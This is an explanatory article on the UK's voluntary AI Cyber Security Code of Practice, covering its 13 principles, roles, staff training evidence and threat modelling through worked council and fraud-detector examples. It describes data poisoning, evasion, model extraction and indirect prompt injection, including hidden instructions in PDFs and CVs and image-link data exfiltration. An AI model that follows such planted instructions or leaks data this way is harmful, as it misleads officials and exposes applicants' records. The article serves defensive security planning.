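# The thirteen principles of the UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

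## The code, the organisations it addresses and the attacks it has in mind

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code's thirteen principles contain 72 numbered provisions and cover an AI system from the decision to build it to the deletion of its data. DSIT argues that AI needs a separate code because it differs from other software in ways that affect security. Unlike a conventional program, which does what its programmers wrote, a trained model does what it has learned from data. Someone who can tamper with that data, or with the text the model reads while it works, can therefore change its behaviour without touching the software around it.

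The code is voluntary, though data protection law and other rules still apply. DSIT describes it as an addendum to the government's Software Security Code of Practice, which covers software in general but was published later, in May 2025 (DSIT, 2025). Much of the content comes from guidelines for secure AI development that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. DSIT's 2024 consultation document, *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, names those guidelines as the basis of the draft code.

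The consultation drew 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 people and organisations who answered the main question supported a voluntary code followed by an international standard. Among the 11% who opposed the plan, some wanted compulsory requirements immediately. Fewer respondents were satisfied with the level of detail, with 45% saying the draft gave organisations enough to act on and 32% saying it did not. DSIT did not want the code to be prescriptive, so it commissioned a separate implementation guide instead of adding sub-provisions. As a result, many provisions are a single sentence long and leave the method open.

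The code covers AI systems that will be deployed, including generative AI. DSIT did not design it for academics who build and test systems only for research. Firms that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside its scope too, and DSIT refers them to its codes on software and on cyber governance.

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has since adopted nearly the same text twice, first as technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and then as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. ETSI (2025) gave the same count of 13 principles, 72 items and five phases for the technical specification. The provisions in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) match the UK's almost word for word but are numbered differently. For example, provision 5.3.1 of the code is 5.2.1-3.1 in the standard. ETSI also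 added notes that link the code's roles to those in the EU's AI Act.

At the launch, in the UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*, ministers promised to update the code to mirror the ETSI version. In January 2026, the technology trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) described the update as coming soon. There is still no sign of the update, but the delay matters little because the two texts are so similar. In May 2026 the code's official page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), listed no changes since publication, and the ministerial answer that UK Parliament (2026) recorded on 10 June mentions the code and the standard but no revision.

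### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

DSIT sorts the principles into five phases. In the table, a provision counts under "shall" if it contains that word anywhere, and under "should" only if it contains no stronger term.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | 9 | 8 | 1 |
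| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Secure infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 | 4 | 1 |
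| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **72** | **49** | **23** |

The code has 26 provisions in design, 31 in development, 5 in deployment, 8 in maintenance and 2 at end of life. The phases are a loose guide to when the work is done. For example, the duties to warn users before a model changes (7.4) and to write and test an incident plan (6.5) are listed under development, although both matter most once the system is running.

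The three verbs come from the drafting conventions of standards bodies. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" something an organisation is free to do. Because adoption is voluntary, an organisation can skip a "shall" provision, but it cannot then fairly claim to follow the code. Only provision 8.3 uses "may" to grant a permission. It allows Developers to show their log of prompt and configuration changes to the people who use the model.

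The figure of 49 slightly overstates how much DSIT requires, because four provisions (2.7, 3.1, 3.2 and 8.1) contain both "shall" and "should". This matters most in 3.1, which requires organisations to analyse threats to their systems but only recommends that the analysis cover attacks specific to AI.

The code mostly makes recommendations on three subjects that a security team might expect to be central to it: human oversight, testing and monitoring. On human oversight, four of the five provisions are recommendations, and the fifth (4.3) applies only where an organisation already relies on oversight to control a risk. On testing, DSIT requires tests before release and before deployment, but only recommends using independent testers, sharing the findings, and checking whether a model's outputs reveal its training data. On monitoring, the code requires System Operators to keep logs (12.1)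 but only recommends that they analyse them (12.2), so a company could meet every requirement under Principle 12 without opening its logs.

### Four example systems and five roles

DSIT commissioned the implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, works through the provisions with four kinds of system:

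- A chatbot on an external model. An organisation takes a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text to understand and produce language) from an outside provider and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. The guide's variants include a small shop whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders, a hospital that gives general health advice, and a local council that handles planning applications.
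- A fraud detector. A mid-size software company picks an openly available classification model, trains it further on additional data and hosts the result. It looks for fraudulent patterns in financial transactions and uses nothing but transaction data.
- A commercial model provider. A technology company develops a model that handles text, audio and images, and sells access to it through an API.
- A small open-access team. A small organisation builds a language model for a particular field, such as contract negotiation, releases it openly and earns its money from support agreements.

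The measures in the guide are examples, and an organisation can meet a provision in other ways. The code does not define "regularly", but Sotiropoulos defines it as anything from continuous or daily action where the risk is high to quarterly or yearly action where it is low.

DSIT assigns duties to roles rather than to types of company. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure, or does so for someone else under contract. A Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data a system needs, and may also set policies for using that data. (The draft used "data controller", which DSIT dropped because the term already has a meaning in data protection law.) An End-user is an employee or consumer who uses the system.

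One organisation often holds several of these roles. The fraud company is a Developer because it adapts a model and a System Operator because it hosts the adapted model. If it also decides who may see and change the transaction data, it is a Data Custodian as well. The shop with the chatbot is both Developer and System Operator, since it builds a system on another company's model and then runs it. The company that provides the model is the Developer of that model. DSIT's table of typical cases classes an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a Developer only, although by DSIT's definitions a firm that also deploys the system is a System Operator too.

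The fifth group, Affected Entities, covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Taken literally, this excludes a cardholder whose payment the fraud detector blocks, because that person is directly affected. DSIT created the group after respondents pointed out that "end-user" left out consumers and technologies affected by AI, so the definition probably means those affected by a system they don't use. But the government response repeats the phrase, and ETSI kept it in the December 2025 standard. The wording has little practical effect, because only one provision (10.3) mentions Affected Entities, and it is a recommendation to support them during and after a security incident.

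Most principles open with a line naming the roles to which they primarily apply, but the subject of each provision is a more reliable guide to who is responsible for what. The line for Principle 2 omits Data Custodians, yet provision 2.5 gives them a duty to make sure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. Principle 7 lists Data Custodians but gives them no duties, and Principle 10 has no such line. Even End-users, who otherwise appear as people to inform and protect, have one duty, which is to guard sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.4).

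### The attacks

A trained model contains a large set of numbers, the model weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. An attacker can interfere with those examples or with the inputs the finished model receives, and can also study the outputs it returns.

Data poisoning means planting malicious data in the training set to change how the model behaves. Suppose the fraud company retrains its detector every month and treats each payment that no cardholder disputed as honest. A gang could open accounts, make several hundred small payments that share an unusual feature, such as one odd amount at one type of shop, and dispute none of them. The next version of the detector may learn that this feature marks an honest payment, and the gang can then make payments with the same feature on stolen cards. DSIT warns under Principle 8 that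 Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input so that the model misclassifies it. A thief who wants to buy £900 of goods with a stolen card might split the purchase into nine payments, spread them over two days and choose shops the cardholder already uses, so that each payment scores just below the fraud detector's alarm threshold.

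Finding that level takes practice, and an attacker can practise on a copy of the model. Copying or approximating a model by querying it many times is called model extraction. If the fraud company shows merchants a risk score for each payment, someone with a merchant account could submit thousands of test payments, record the scores and train a second model on the results. Even an inexact copy would let them rehearse evasion out of the company's sight. For the commercial model provider, the risk is that a competitor could collect answers through the API and train a cheaper rival on them.

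Two further attacks target the training data. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to recover sensitive information from the data it was trained on. If a law firm trained an open-access language model on its case files, a user who typed in the opening lines of a settlement letter might get back the rest, including the client's name and the sum. Membership inference is used only to find out whether a given record was in the training set. It can work because models tend to make more confident predictions about records they trained on than about similar new ones. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the fraud company had trained its detector on one bank's confirmed fraud cases, a match would reveal that a particular person banks there and has been a victim of fraud.

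Prompt injection targets language models, including the one behind the chatbot. The model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any documents it has to read as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. A user can exploit this directly by typing an instruction that contradicts the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the model will read later. For example, an applicant could send the council a planning document containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to report that the application meets every requirement. An officer who opened the file would not see it. If the chatbot can also write to the council's records, the attack could produce a false entry as well as a misleading summary.

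None of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection by name. DSIT mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that justify having a code for AI, and the glossary has no entry for it. Several provisions are still relevant to it, including the requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs (2.2) and the limits on what an AI system may do in other systems (2.6). The omission could nevertheless mislead readers, because the AI-specific attacks that 3.1 gives as examples (data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference) all concern training data. A council that rents its model through an API and trains nothing itself has to leave most of the defence against those attacks to the provider, but anyone who can send the council a document can attempt a prompt injection. Sotiropoulos does define prompt injection and lists it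 among the most common threats, along with others that the provisions don't name, such as flooding a model with requests until it stops responding.

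## Training staff and deciding whether to build the system

Principle 1 is meant to make staff aware of threats to AI security. For example, a council officer who knows that a planning document can contain hidden instructions has some reason to doubt a chatbot's glowing summary of it. DSIT requires organisations to add AI security to their existing cyber security training, keep the content current (1.1) and tailor it to people's jobs (1.1.1). Organisations must also require all staff to keep up with new AI-related threats and any known mitigations (1.2), so a yearly course alone isn't enough. DSIT recommends sharing these updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters (1.2.1).

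The Code also requires developers to have training in secure coding and system design for AI (1.2.2). This is a separate duty, although it is numbered under general awareness. The word "developers" is lowercase in the provision, so it probably means people who write code, not organisations in the Developer role. On that reading, the duty covers the shop's engineer who connects a rented model to the order database, even though the shop trains no models.

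### A syllabus by role

Sotiropoulos bases the training syllabus in the UK government's implementation guide mostly on free material. For language models, the main text is OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. For other models, the main text is OWASP's AI Exchange, which covers attacks such as poisoning and evasion. Guidance from the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies to both kinds of model.

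| Who | Full programme | Lighter version |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | AI concepts, personal and confidential data, false outputs, overreliance, how to spot a threat and whom to tell | Self-study of the ICO and OWASP material |
| Engineers | Secure coding, AI-specific weaknesses, threat modelling, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws) | Coding standards that link to public guidelines, code review, mentoring |
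| Chief information security officer | Governance, incident response, regulation | Same topics; one person may cover several roles |
| Risk officers | Risk frameworks, AI threat modelling, mitigations | As above |
| IT operations | Running and maintaining security controls in live systems | As above |
| Everyone, between courses | Review of the material at least once a year, bulletins, news feeds, conferences | One person tracks changes, logs the important ones and raises them in team sessions |

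The table leaves out two groups because the guide omits them. It has no row for Data Custodians, although Principle 1 applies to them. It also has no row for people who use a system's output in their work, such as the planning officer, so they get only the general course.

As an example, the guide recommends teaching chatbot engineers to validate inputs as a defence against prompt injection. Validation works well on an order number, which has a fixed format. But an instruction hidden in a planning application is ordinary English, and a filter may be unable to tell it from the rest of the document. Engineers should therefore learn from the start that some injections will get through.

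### Whether training changes what people do

There is little research on training against AI attacks, but a good deal on training against phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent email to get someone to click a link or give up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. Every employee was due one simulated phishing email in each of eight campaigns during 2023. The organisation had randomly divided staff into five groups. In four, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or about that particular email. Those in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error message.

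Training helped slightly. The trained groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group, and their click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake Outlook password message and 30.8% for a fake vacation policy. One reason training had so little effect is that few people read the lesson. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Staff who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who were shown one but didn't finish it, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

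Ho and colleagues also looked at the compulsory annual course, which is closer to what provision 1.1 asks for. Staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as staff whose training was more than a year out of date, so retaking the course added little. The study left out anyone who had never been assigned the course, so it couldn't measure the effect on people taking it for the first time.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) came closer to that comparison, with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Most took compulsory lectures with a quiz, and about half of these also did interactive exercises. A control group of 462 had no training until the study ended. Training made no significant difference to clicking or reporting. But at a click rate of about 10%, a control group that small has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points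 either way, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

The main contrary result comes from 20 European companies with over 1,300 staff, where anyone who fell for a test email had to finish a short course before going back to work. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports that unsafe actions fell from 8.5% of emails in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Making the course compulsory may well help, given how few people in San Diego finished a voluntary lesson. However, the study had no untrained group, and the emails varied from month to month, fooling between 0% and 36% of recipients. The paper also notes that about 70% of people who failed once didn't fail again. But that is roughly what one would expect if nobody had learned anything, because at the study's average failure rate of 5.1%, a person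 has a 77% chance of getting through the next five emails.

Two studies deal with AI directly. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, gave 76 people a three-minute lesson on AI risks and 75 others an equally short one on passwords, backups and updates. On a quiz straight afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. The quiz tested the principles the first group had just been taught, so the result is weak evidence of what either group would do at work a month later.

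In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) observed 303 people working with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email) that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed which candidate the agent recommended. Among participants who had seen a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. IT professionals did no better than other users. Most of those who noticed an attack after the stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers did not check whether they were. Some who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, so a drill should end by telling people what they missed.

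None of these studies tests the training that the code requires for developers. That training may be more useful than the general course, because one engineer who limits what a chatbot can access protects every user. For other staff, the evidence suggests a small benefit at best. An organisation that follows the code still has to run the training, but it shouldn't list "staff training" in a risk assessment as the control that stops prompt injection.

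### Measuring behaviour

Attendance records show only that staff attended the training. The council could learn more by hiding a harmless instruction in a dummy planning application, such as one to cite a policy that doesn't exist. It would then record how many officers pass on the chatbot's summary, how many report it, and how long the first report takes.

Comparing groups is harder. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably, so most organisations are too small to run a proper trial. A large one could train half its staff a few months before the other half and test both with the same document. A small one would do better to measure the time to the first report, because a single early report can protect everybody else if somebody reads it and acts on it. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations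 of email and training group, someone reported the email before anyone clicked.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, clicking, or the lesson that follows it, raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Most repeat clicking came from some people being more likely to click in general, and they probably need technical protection more than another lesson. The content of the lesson mattered too, and pages that explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed the tendency to click again.

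### Deciding whether to build

Under Provision 2.1, a System Operator or Developer deciding whether to create an AI system must document the business need, the AI security risks of meeting it this way, and how it would reduce those risks. DSIT doesn't require anyone to consider alternatives or to pick the safest. But the guide's examples do raise alternatives, and it is hard to describe a need honestly without asking whether something simpler would meet it.

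Suppose the shop wants to use sentiment analysis to find out whether its customer reviews are favourable. Sotiropoulos recommends considering an algorithm built for that task before a large language model. A small classifier returns only "positive", "negative" or "neutral". A malicious reviewer might trick it into giving the wrong label, or poison it if the shop retrains it on new reviews, but no review can make it email a customer or reveal a system prompt. The shop could get much of the same protection by giving a language model no access to other systems and using software to restrict its output to those three words. So the assessment should compare whole systems, including what each can access, and not just models.

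For the fraud detector, the guide suggests gradient boosting, a simpler model than a deep neural network, because people may need to explain the detector's decisions. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. An analyst can estimate how much the amount, the time of day or the type of shop raised or lowered a payment's score, which is usually harder with a deep network. If tests show that the boosted trees catch nearly as much fraud, the company has a good reason to choose them. However, they are no safer against evasion or model extraction, and a detailed explanation could show a thief what to change next time.

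The small open-access team has already decided to use a language model for contracts, so it now has to choose between adapting an existing model and building one from scratch. Adapting a model is quicker but may mean sending confidential contracts to the model's provider. If the team builds its own, the contracts stay in-house, but it has to secure the storage and control access itself. Which option is safer depends on how sensitive the contracts are and whether the team can protect them.

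The guide's risk assessment covers how sensitive the data is, how much there will be, which other systems the AI will connect to, and how large and complex the model is. If the project involves personal data, the organisation also records the risks in a data protection impact assessment, which UK organisations use to analyse a project's risks to people's privacy. The fraud company might score each risk with the ICO's toolkit and consult specialists in financial regulation. A large organisation can use a short checklist for most proposals and send only high-impact ones for full assessment, while the small team can describe its method on a wiki page. Detailed threat modelling comes later, once there is a design to analyse.

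The most common mistake is to write the assessment after someone has signed the contract, when the stated need tends to just describe the product.

### The Data Custodian's review

If the Data Custodian is part of the Developer's organisation, provision 2.1.1 requires the Developer to include the custodian in discussions about what the system is for and what data it needs. Provision 2.5 requires the custodian to ensure that the intended use suits both the sensitivity of the training data and the controls that protect it.

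For the fraud company's custodian, how a model will be used matters as much as the data it was trained on. The custodian might reasonably approve a model trained on a bank's confirmed fraud cases if only the company's investigators will see its scores. Suppose the sales team then proposes to show the scores to merchants. The model and its training data haven't changed, but outsiders could now attempt model extraction or membership inference. The custodian could refuse, or allow merchants to see only "accept" or "refer". Provision 2.5 doesn't specify when to repeat the review, but a new group of users is an obvious reason to do so.

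For the fraud detector, the guide recommends that the developers explain the risk of the model memorising personal data, and that the custodian then sign off each feature (item of information the model uses) that involves such data. The commercial model provider would use a board with legal and data protection experts. The small team names one of its members as acting custodian, and that person may well be reviewing their own work. Even an informal review by someone outside the team would help.

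The wording of provision 2.5 fits a rented chatbot badly because, taken literally, it covers only training data. The council's custodian probably can't find out what the provider trained its model on, and the council's own sensitive data is in the records the chatbot reads while it works. The guide is more useful here because it has the custodian review what the chatbot is for, who may use it and what it may access.

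A custodian needs the authority to stop a project in order to "ensure" anything. The code doesn't mention that authority, so the organisation has to grant it.

### A channel for staff to report risks

Under provision 2.5.1, organisations should encourage employees to report security risks in AI systems and should have safeguards. These reports go through an internal channel, separate from the public policy for outsiders who find a vulnerability. For a chatbot, Sotiropoulos suggests a dedicated messaging channel and a template for reporting problems such as leaked data. The fraud company would accept anonymous reports and tell staff what it did about them. The commercial provider would keep a central register, and the small team would log risks as tickets on its work board.

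DSIT makes this a recommendation and the training a requirement. The phishing research suggests it would have made more sense to do the reverse, or at least to require both. If one officer reports a strange summary, the council can withdraw a document before others rely on it, even if most of the officer's colleagues learned nothing from the course.

### Evidence for an assessor

The guide contains no conformity checks because the UK government left those to standards bodies and the assurance industry, but the provisions suggest what to ask for.

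| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.1.1 | Course material with revision dates, a syllabus for each role, results of drills | One course for everyone, with only attendance figures |
| 1.2, 1.2.1 | Recent bulletins that name a threat and what to do about it | Nothing since the last annual course |
| 1.2.2 | Training records for everyone who writes code for the system, and code reviews that raise AI-specific problems | Training only for data scientists |
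| 2.1 | A dated assessment of the need, the risks and the mitigations, with the alternatives considered | A need that only the chosen product could meet |
| 2.1.1, 2.5 | Minutes showing the custodian's part, and a signed review that names the permitted uses | Approval of a dataset with no mention of its use |
| 2.5.1 | Reports from staff, with response times and outcomes | An empty log |

The quickest way to check the decision step is to compare dates, since the assessment should be older than the contract or the first code. An assessor could also ask to see a proposal that was changed or stopped because of the assessment or by the custodian. If an organisation has approved dozens of systems and can't produce such a proposal, it probably completes its assessments after making the decision.

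## Threat modelling and accepting residual risk

Before a project starts, an organisation can only assess its risks roughly. Once there is a design, provision 3.1 requires Developers and System Operators to analyse the threats to it and manage the risks. They usually do this by writing a threat model, which lists what an attacker could do to the system, how much harm each attack would cause and what would stop it. DSIT only recommends regular reviews, but provision 3.1.1 requires a new analysis when settings change.

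The UK government's implementation guide suggests that organisations approve a deployment only after completing a threat model. It excuses small organisations from this condition and suggests they use a standard template and a free diagramming tool for their threat modelling.

### Drawing the system and listing the threats

Suppose the council lets applicants upload PDFs to its planning website, where a chatbot built on a rented model summarises each one for the officer deciding the application. The chatbot can't send messages or change records, and it needs only the text of each PDF.

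Threat modelling starts with a diagram of the system. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends tracing how data, instructions and actions move through the system, and naming an owner or supplier for each component. In this example, the applicant sends the PDF to the council's web server. A program extracts the text, adds the system prompt and sends both to the provider's model. The model returns a summary, which the officer reads in a browser.

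The council then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between people or systems that it trusts to different degrees. One lies between the applicant and the web server, and another between the council and the provider. The boundary between the summary and the officer's browser is easier to miss because the summary looks like the council's own work. An applicant may have influenced the wording, so the browser shouldn't run code or load images from the summary.

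The council can use a public catalogue to find the threats at each boundary. The OWASP AI Exchange has a series of questions about the system, and the answers lead to the relevant threats and their controls. For example, anyone who puts outsiders' documents into a prompt should consider indirect prompt injection, and anyone who trains a model should consider data poisoning. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques and includes case studies. The Exchange is probably the easier start for a council with no AI security specialist, while ATLAS is more useful for judging likelihood. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity level for each technique, based on the evidence that it works. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

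Both catalogues change often. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and that their project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A threat model should therefore give the ATLAS version, or the date of the Exchange copy, that it is based on. The Exchange covers only threats to AI assets, so the council has to add other threats itself, such as a PDF that exploits a bug in the text extractor.

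The council's threat model can cover model inversion and membership inference briefly, because the council doesn't train any models and the OWASP AI Exchange rates both attacks as typically low to zero risk for generative AI.

### Scoring the PDF summariser

OWASP's risk rating method starts from the formula risk = likelihood × impact. The council could score each from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means the attack needs access or skill that few people have, 3 means a determined outsider could manage it, and 5 means the council expects it within months. An impact of 1 is a nuisance, 3 is an error or small leak that staff can put right, and 5 is serious, irreversible harm.

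The council should also set its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, before anyone sees a score. In this example, it won't launch with any risk scored 15 or above. The head of planning must sign off any risk scored 8 to 14, and the service manager can accept anything lower.

| Threat | Before | Controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the PDF produces a false summary | 4 × 4 = 16 | Flag text that is in the file but not visible on the page; mark the document as data in the prompt; give page references, and require officers to check the decisive points | 3 × 3 = 9 |
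| A bug in the text extractor lets a PDF take over the server | 3 × 5 = 15 | Patch the extractor and run it in isolation, with no network access | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| An instruction in one PDF leaks another applicant's document | 3 × 4 = 12 | Start a new session for each application; show summaries as plain text | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Personal data leaks from the provider | 3 × 4 = 12 | Remove personal details that the summary doesn't need; agree short retention | 2 × 3 = 6 |
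| Huge or repeated uploads exhaust the budget | 4 × 2 = 8 | Limit file size and uploads per account; cap spending | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The likelihood of a false summary starts at 4 because any applicant can upload a file, the attack costs nothing and planning permission can be worth a lot of money. It isn't 5 because applicants give their names, which should deter some of them. The controls lower it by only one point, since an attacker can also write the instruction in visible text on page 140. The impact falls from 4 to 3 because officers must compare the decisive points with the application. General vigilance doesn't justify a further reduction, because in the experiment by Li and colleagues even the strongest warning led only a quarter of participants to notice a compromised agent.

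Data could also leak between applicants, even though the chatbot can't send anything. If an officer summarises two applications in one session, an instruction in one could make the model add an image link to its summary, with text from the other application in the web address. If the browser loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. Showing summaries as plain text stops the browser from loading the image, and starting a new session for each application means there is no text from other applicants to steal.

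These numbers rank the threats but don't measure anything. A frequent nuisance (5 × 1) and a rare disaster (1 × 5) get the same score, so a council might reasonably require a senior signature for any threat with an impact of 5. The scores in the "after" column are forecasts until tests confirm them.

Under 3.1.3, System Operators must apply controls in line with their risk tolerance, and may consider cost. A second officer could read every application in full, which would bring the false-summary risk below 9. But if a summary saves twenty minutes and the extra reading takes thirty, the council would do better without the chatbot. According to course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, nobody needs to neutralise every threat completely, and doing so is probably impossible.

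### When prompt injection is a low risk

The implementation guide rates indirect prompt injection as high when an organisation uses a chatbot for recruitment and low when it uses one to summarise internal documents. The recruitment rating is easy to defend because a candidate writes the CV, wants a particular decision and can hide an instruction in the CV to get that decision. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the NCSC's David C, uses the same case to explain the attack.

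The low rating depends on two assumptions that the guide doesn't state: that only trusted staff wrote the documents, and that the chatbot can do nothing except show a summary to the person who asked for it. Internal files often contain outsiders' words, such as a supplier's proposal or a complaint that someone pasted into the minutes. On the council's scale, the scores before controls might be:

| Use | Who could plant an instruction | Worst result | Score |
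|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising staff manuals | A disloyal employee | A misleading summary | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Summarising internal files that quote outsiders | Suppliers, complainants | A misleading summary | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Shortlisting candidates from CVs | Any candidate | An unfair appointment | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Summarising files and email, with power to read mailboxes and send messages | Anyone who can email the council | Theft of confidential records | 4 × 5 = 20 |

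The last system might still appear in the council's records as an internal summariser, but it now has what the OWASP AI Exchange calls the lethal trifecta: an attacker can get text into the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and it can send data out. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on this combination. David C advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the chatbot's tools. OWASP's example threat models for AI agents would be a better starting point for this version than the old PDF model.

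The Exchange goes further than the guide and considers injection a theoretical threat that needs no treatment if the only concern is leaking company data and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. That is sound under those conditions, but few organisations care only about leaks, and a clickable link in a summary is a way to send data out. The guide's high and low ratings are therefore best read as examples. An organisation should base its own ratings on who can supply text and what the system can do, not on what the use is called.

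### The fraud detector's training environment

The council's diagram begins when an applicant uploads a file, but the fraud company's diagram has to begin much earlier because the company trains its model. The guide recommends covering the development environment as well as the live system, and rates the risk of poisoning and evasion as high because missed fraud is expensive.

The drawing would show payment records arriving, cardholder disputes becoming labels, the training server, the stored model and the live detector. Cardholders influence the labels by choosing whether to dispute a payment, which creates a trust boundary that a diagram of the live system would leave out. The company also has to consider someone altering the stored model, or hiding malicious code that runs when a server loads the model file. Model inversion and membership inference need proper scores because the training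 data describes real people's payments.

### New settings and unused abilities

Provision 3.1.1 requires organisations to repeat the process for any security risks that arise from a new or changed setting, at any stage of the system's life. The guide gives an example for each kind of system:

- If the chatbot's operator adds a feedback form, it should consider injection through the form and validate what users enter.
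- If the fraud company changes its detection threshold, input features or geolocation risk tables, it should consider evasion, run stress tests and watch for unusual patterns.
- If the commercial model provider changes how users log in, it should consider unauthorised access, and add rate limits, lockouts and better logs.
- If the small open-access team starts accepting plugins or community contributions, it should check for malicious code.

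In the fraud example, a setting that looks purely commercial can also affect security. If the company raises its alarm threshold from 70 to 80 to reduce false alarms, a thief only has to keep each payment below 80. Someone should decide whether the saving justifies making evasion easier.

A full workshop for every changed setting would be excessive, and the provision doesn't require one. A reviewer can use a change form to check whether the change lets new people supply data, lets the system read or do more, shows its output to anyone new, or weakens a control. If none of these apply, the reviewer records that and moves on. If any do, the team rescores the threats that the change affects.

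The wording doesn't cover a provider replacing the model but keeping its name, because the council hasn't changed any setting. ETSI's standard doesn't resolve this, since it defines threat modelling as part of design and development but repeats the requirement for reviews at any stage. The OWASP AI Exchange has a better list of triggers: a change of model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold. The council should also set a fixed review date, perhaps every six months, because attacks improve even when the system stays the same.

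Provision 3.1.2 requires Developers to manage the risks of abilities that a system doesn't need. The council's model can read images, although the service uses only text. If the program sent whole PDF pages to the model, an applicant could put an instruction inside a picture, where a check on the text would miss it. Sending only the extracted text removes that route. A line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore pictures would be much weaker, because the model might still follow the attacker's instruction.

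The guide recommends similar restrictions elsewhere. A text chatbot's developer should block speech features, and the fraud company should remove image processing from its model. The commercial provider can offer a separate text-only API and a fixed set of voices instead of voice cloning. The small team should disable uses other than legal advice and contract negotiation, but this will be hard to enforce after an open release, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

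### Recording and accepting what remains

After choosing controls, the council has to decide what to do about the remaining risk. The OWASP AI Exchange lists four options: reduce it further, transfer it (through insurance, for example), avoid it by dropping the system or feature, or accept it. Transferring risk by contract may shift some of the cost of a bad planning decision, but the council remains responsible for the decision.

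A useful entry in the risk register would name the false-summary threat, give both scores and list the controls. It would also record that the head of planning accepted a score of 9, and set an expiry date for that acceptance, because acceptance without one tends to become permanent.

Provision 3.4 recommends continuous monitoring and review, and acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. DSIT presumably means higher than in other software, though it doesn't say so. David C explains why this is true of prompt injection. Developers can stop SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, by making the database treat user input strictly as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, so there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. He concludes that if a system can't tolerate the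 remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

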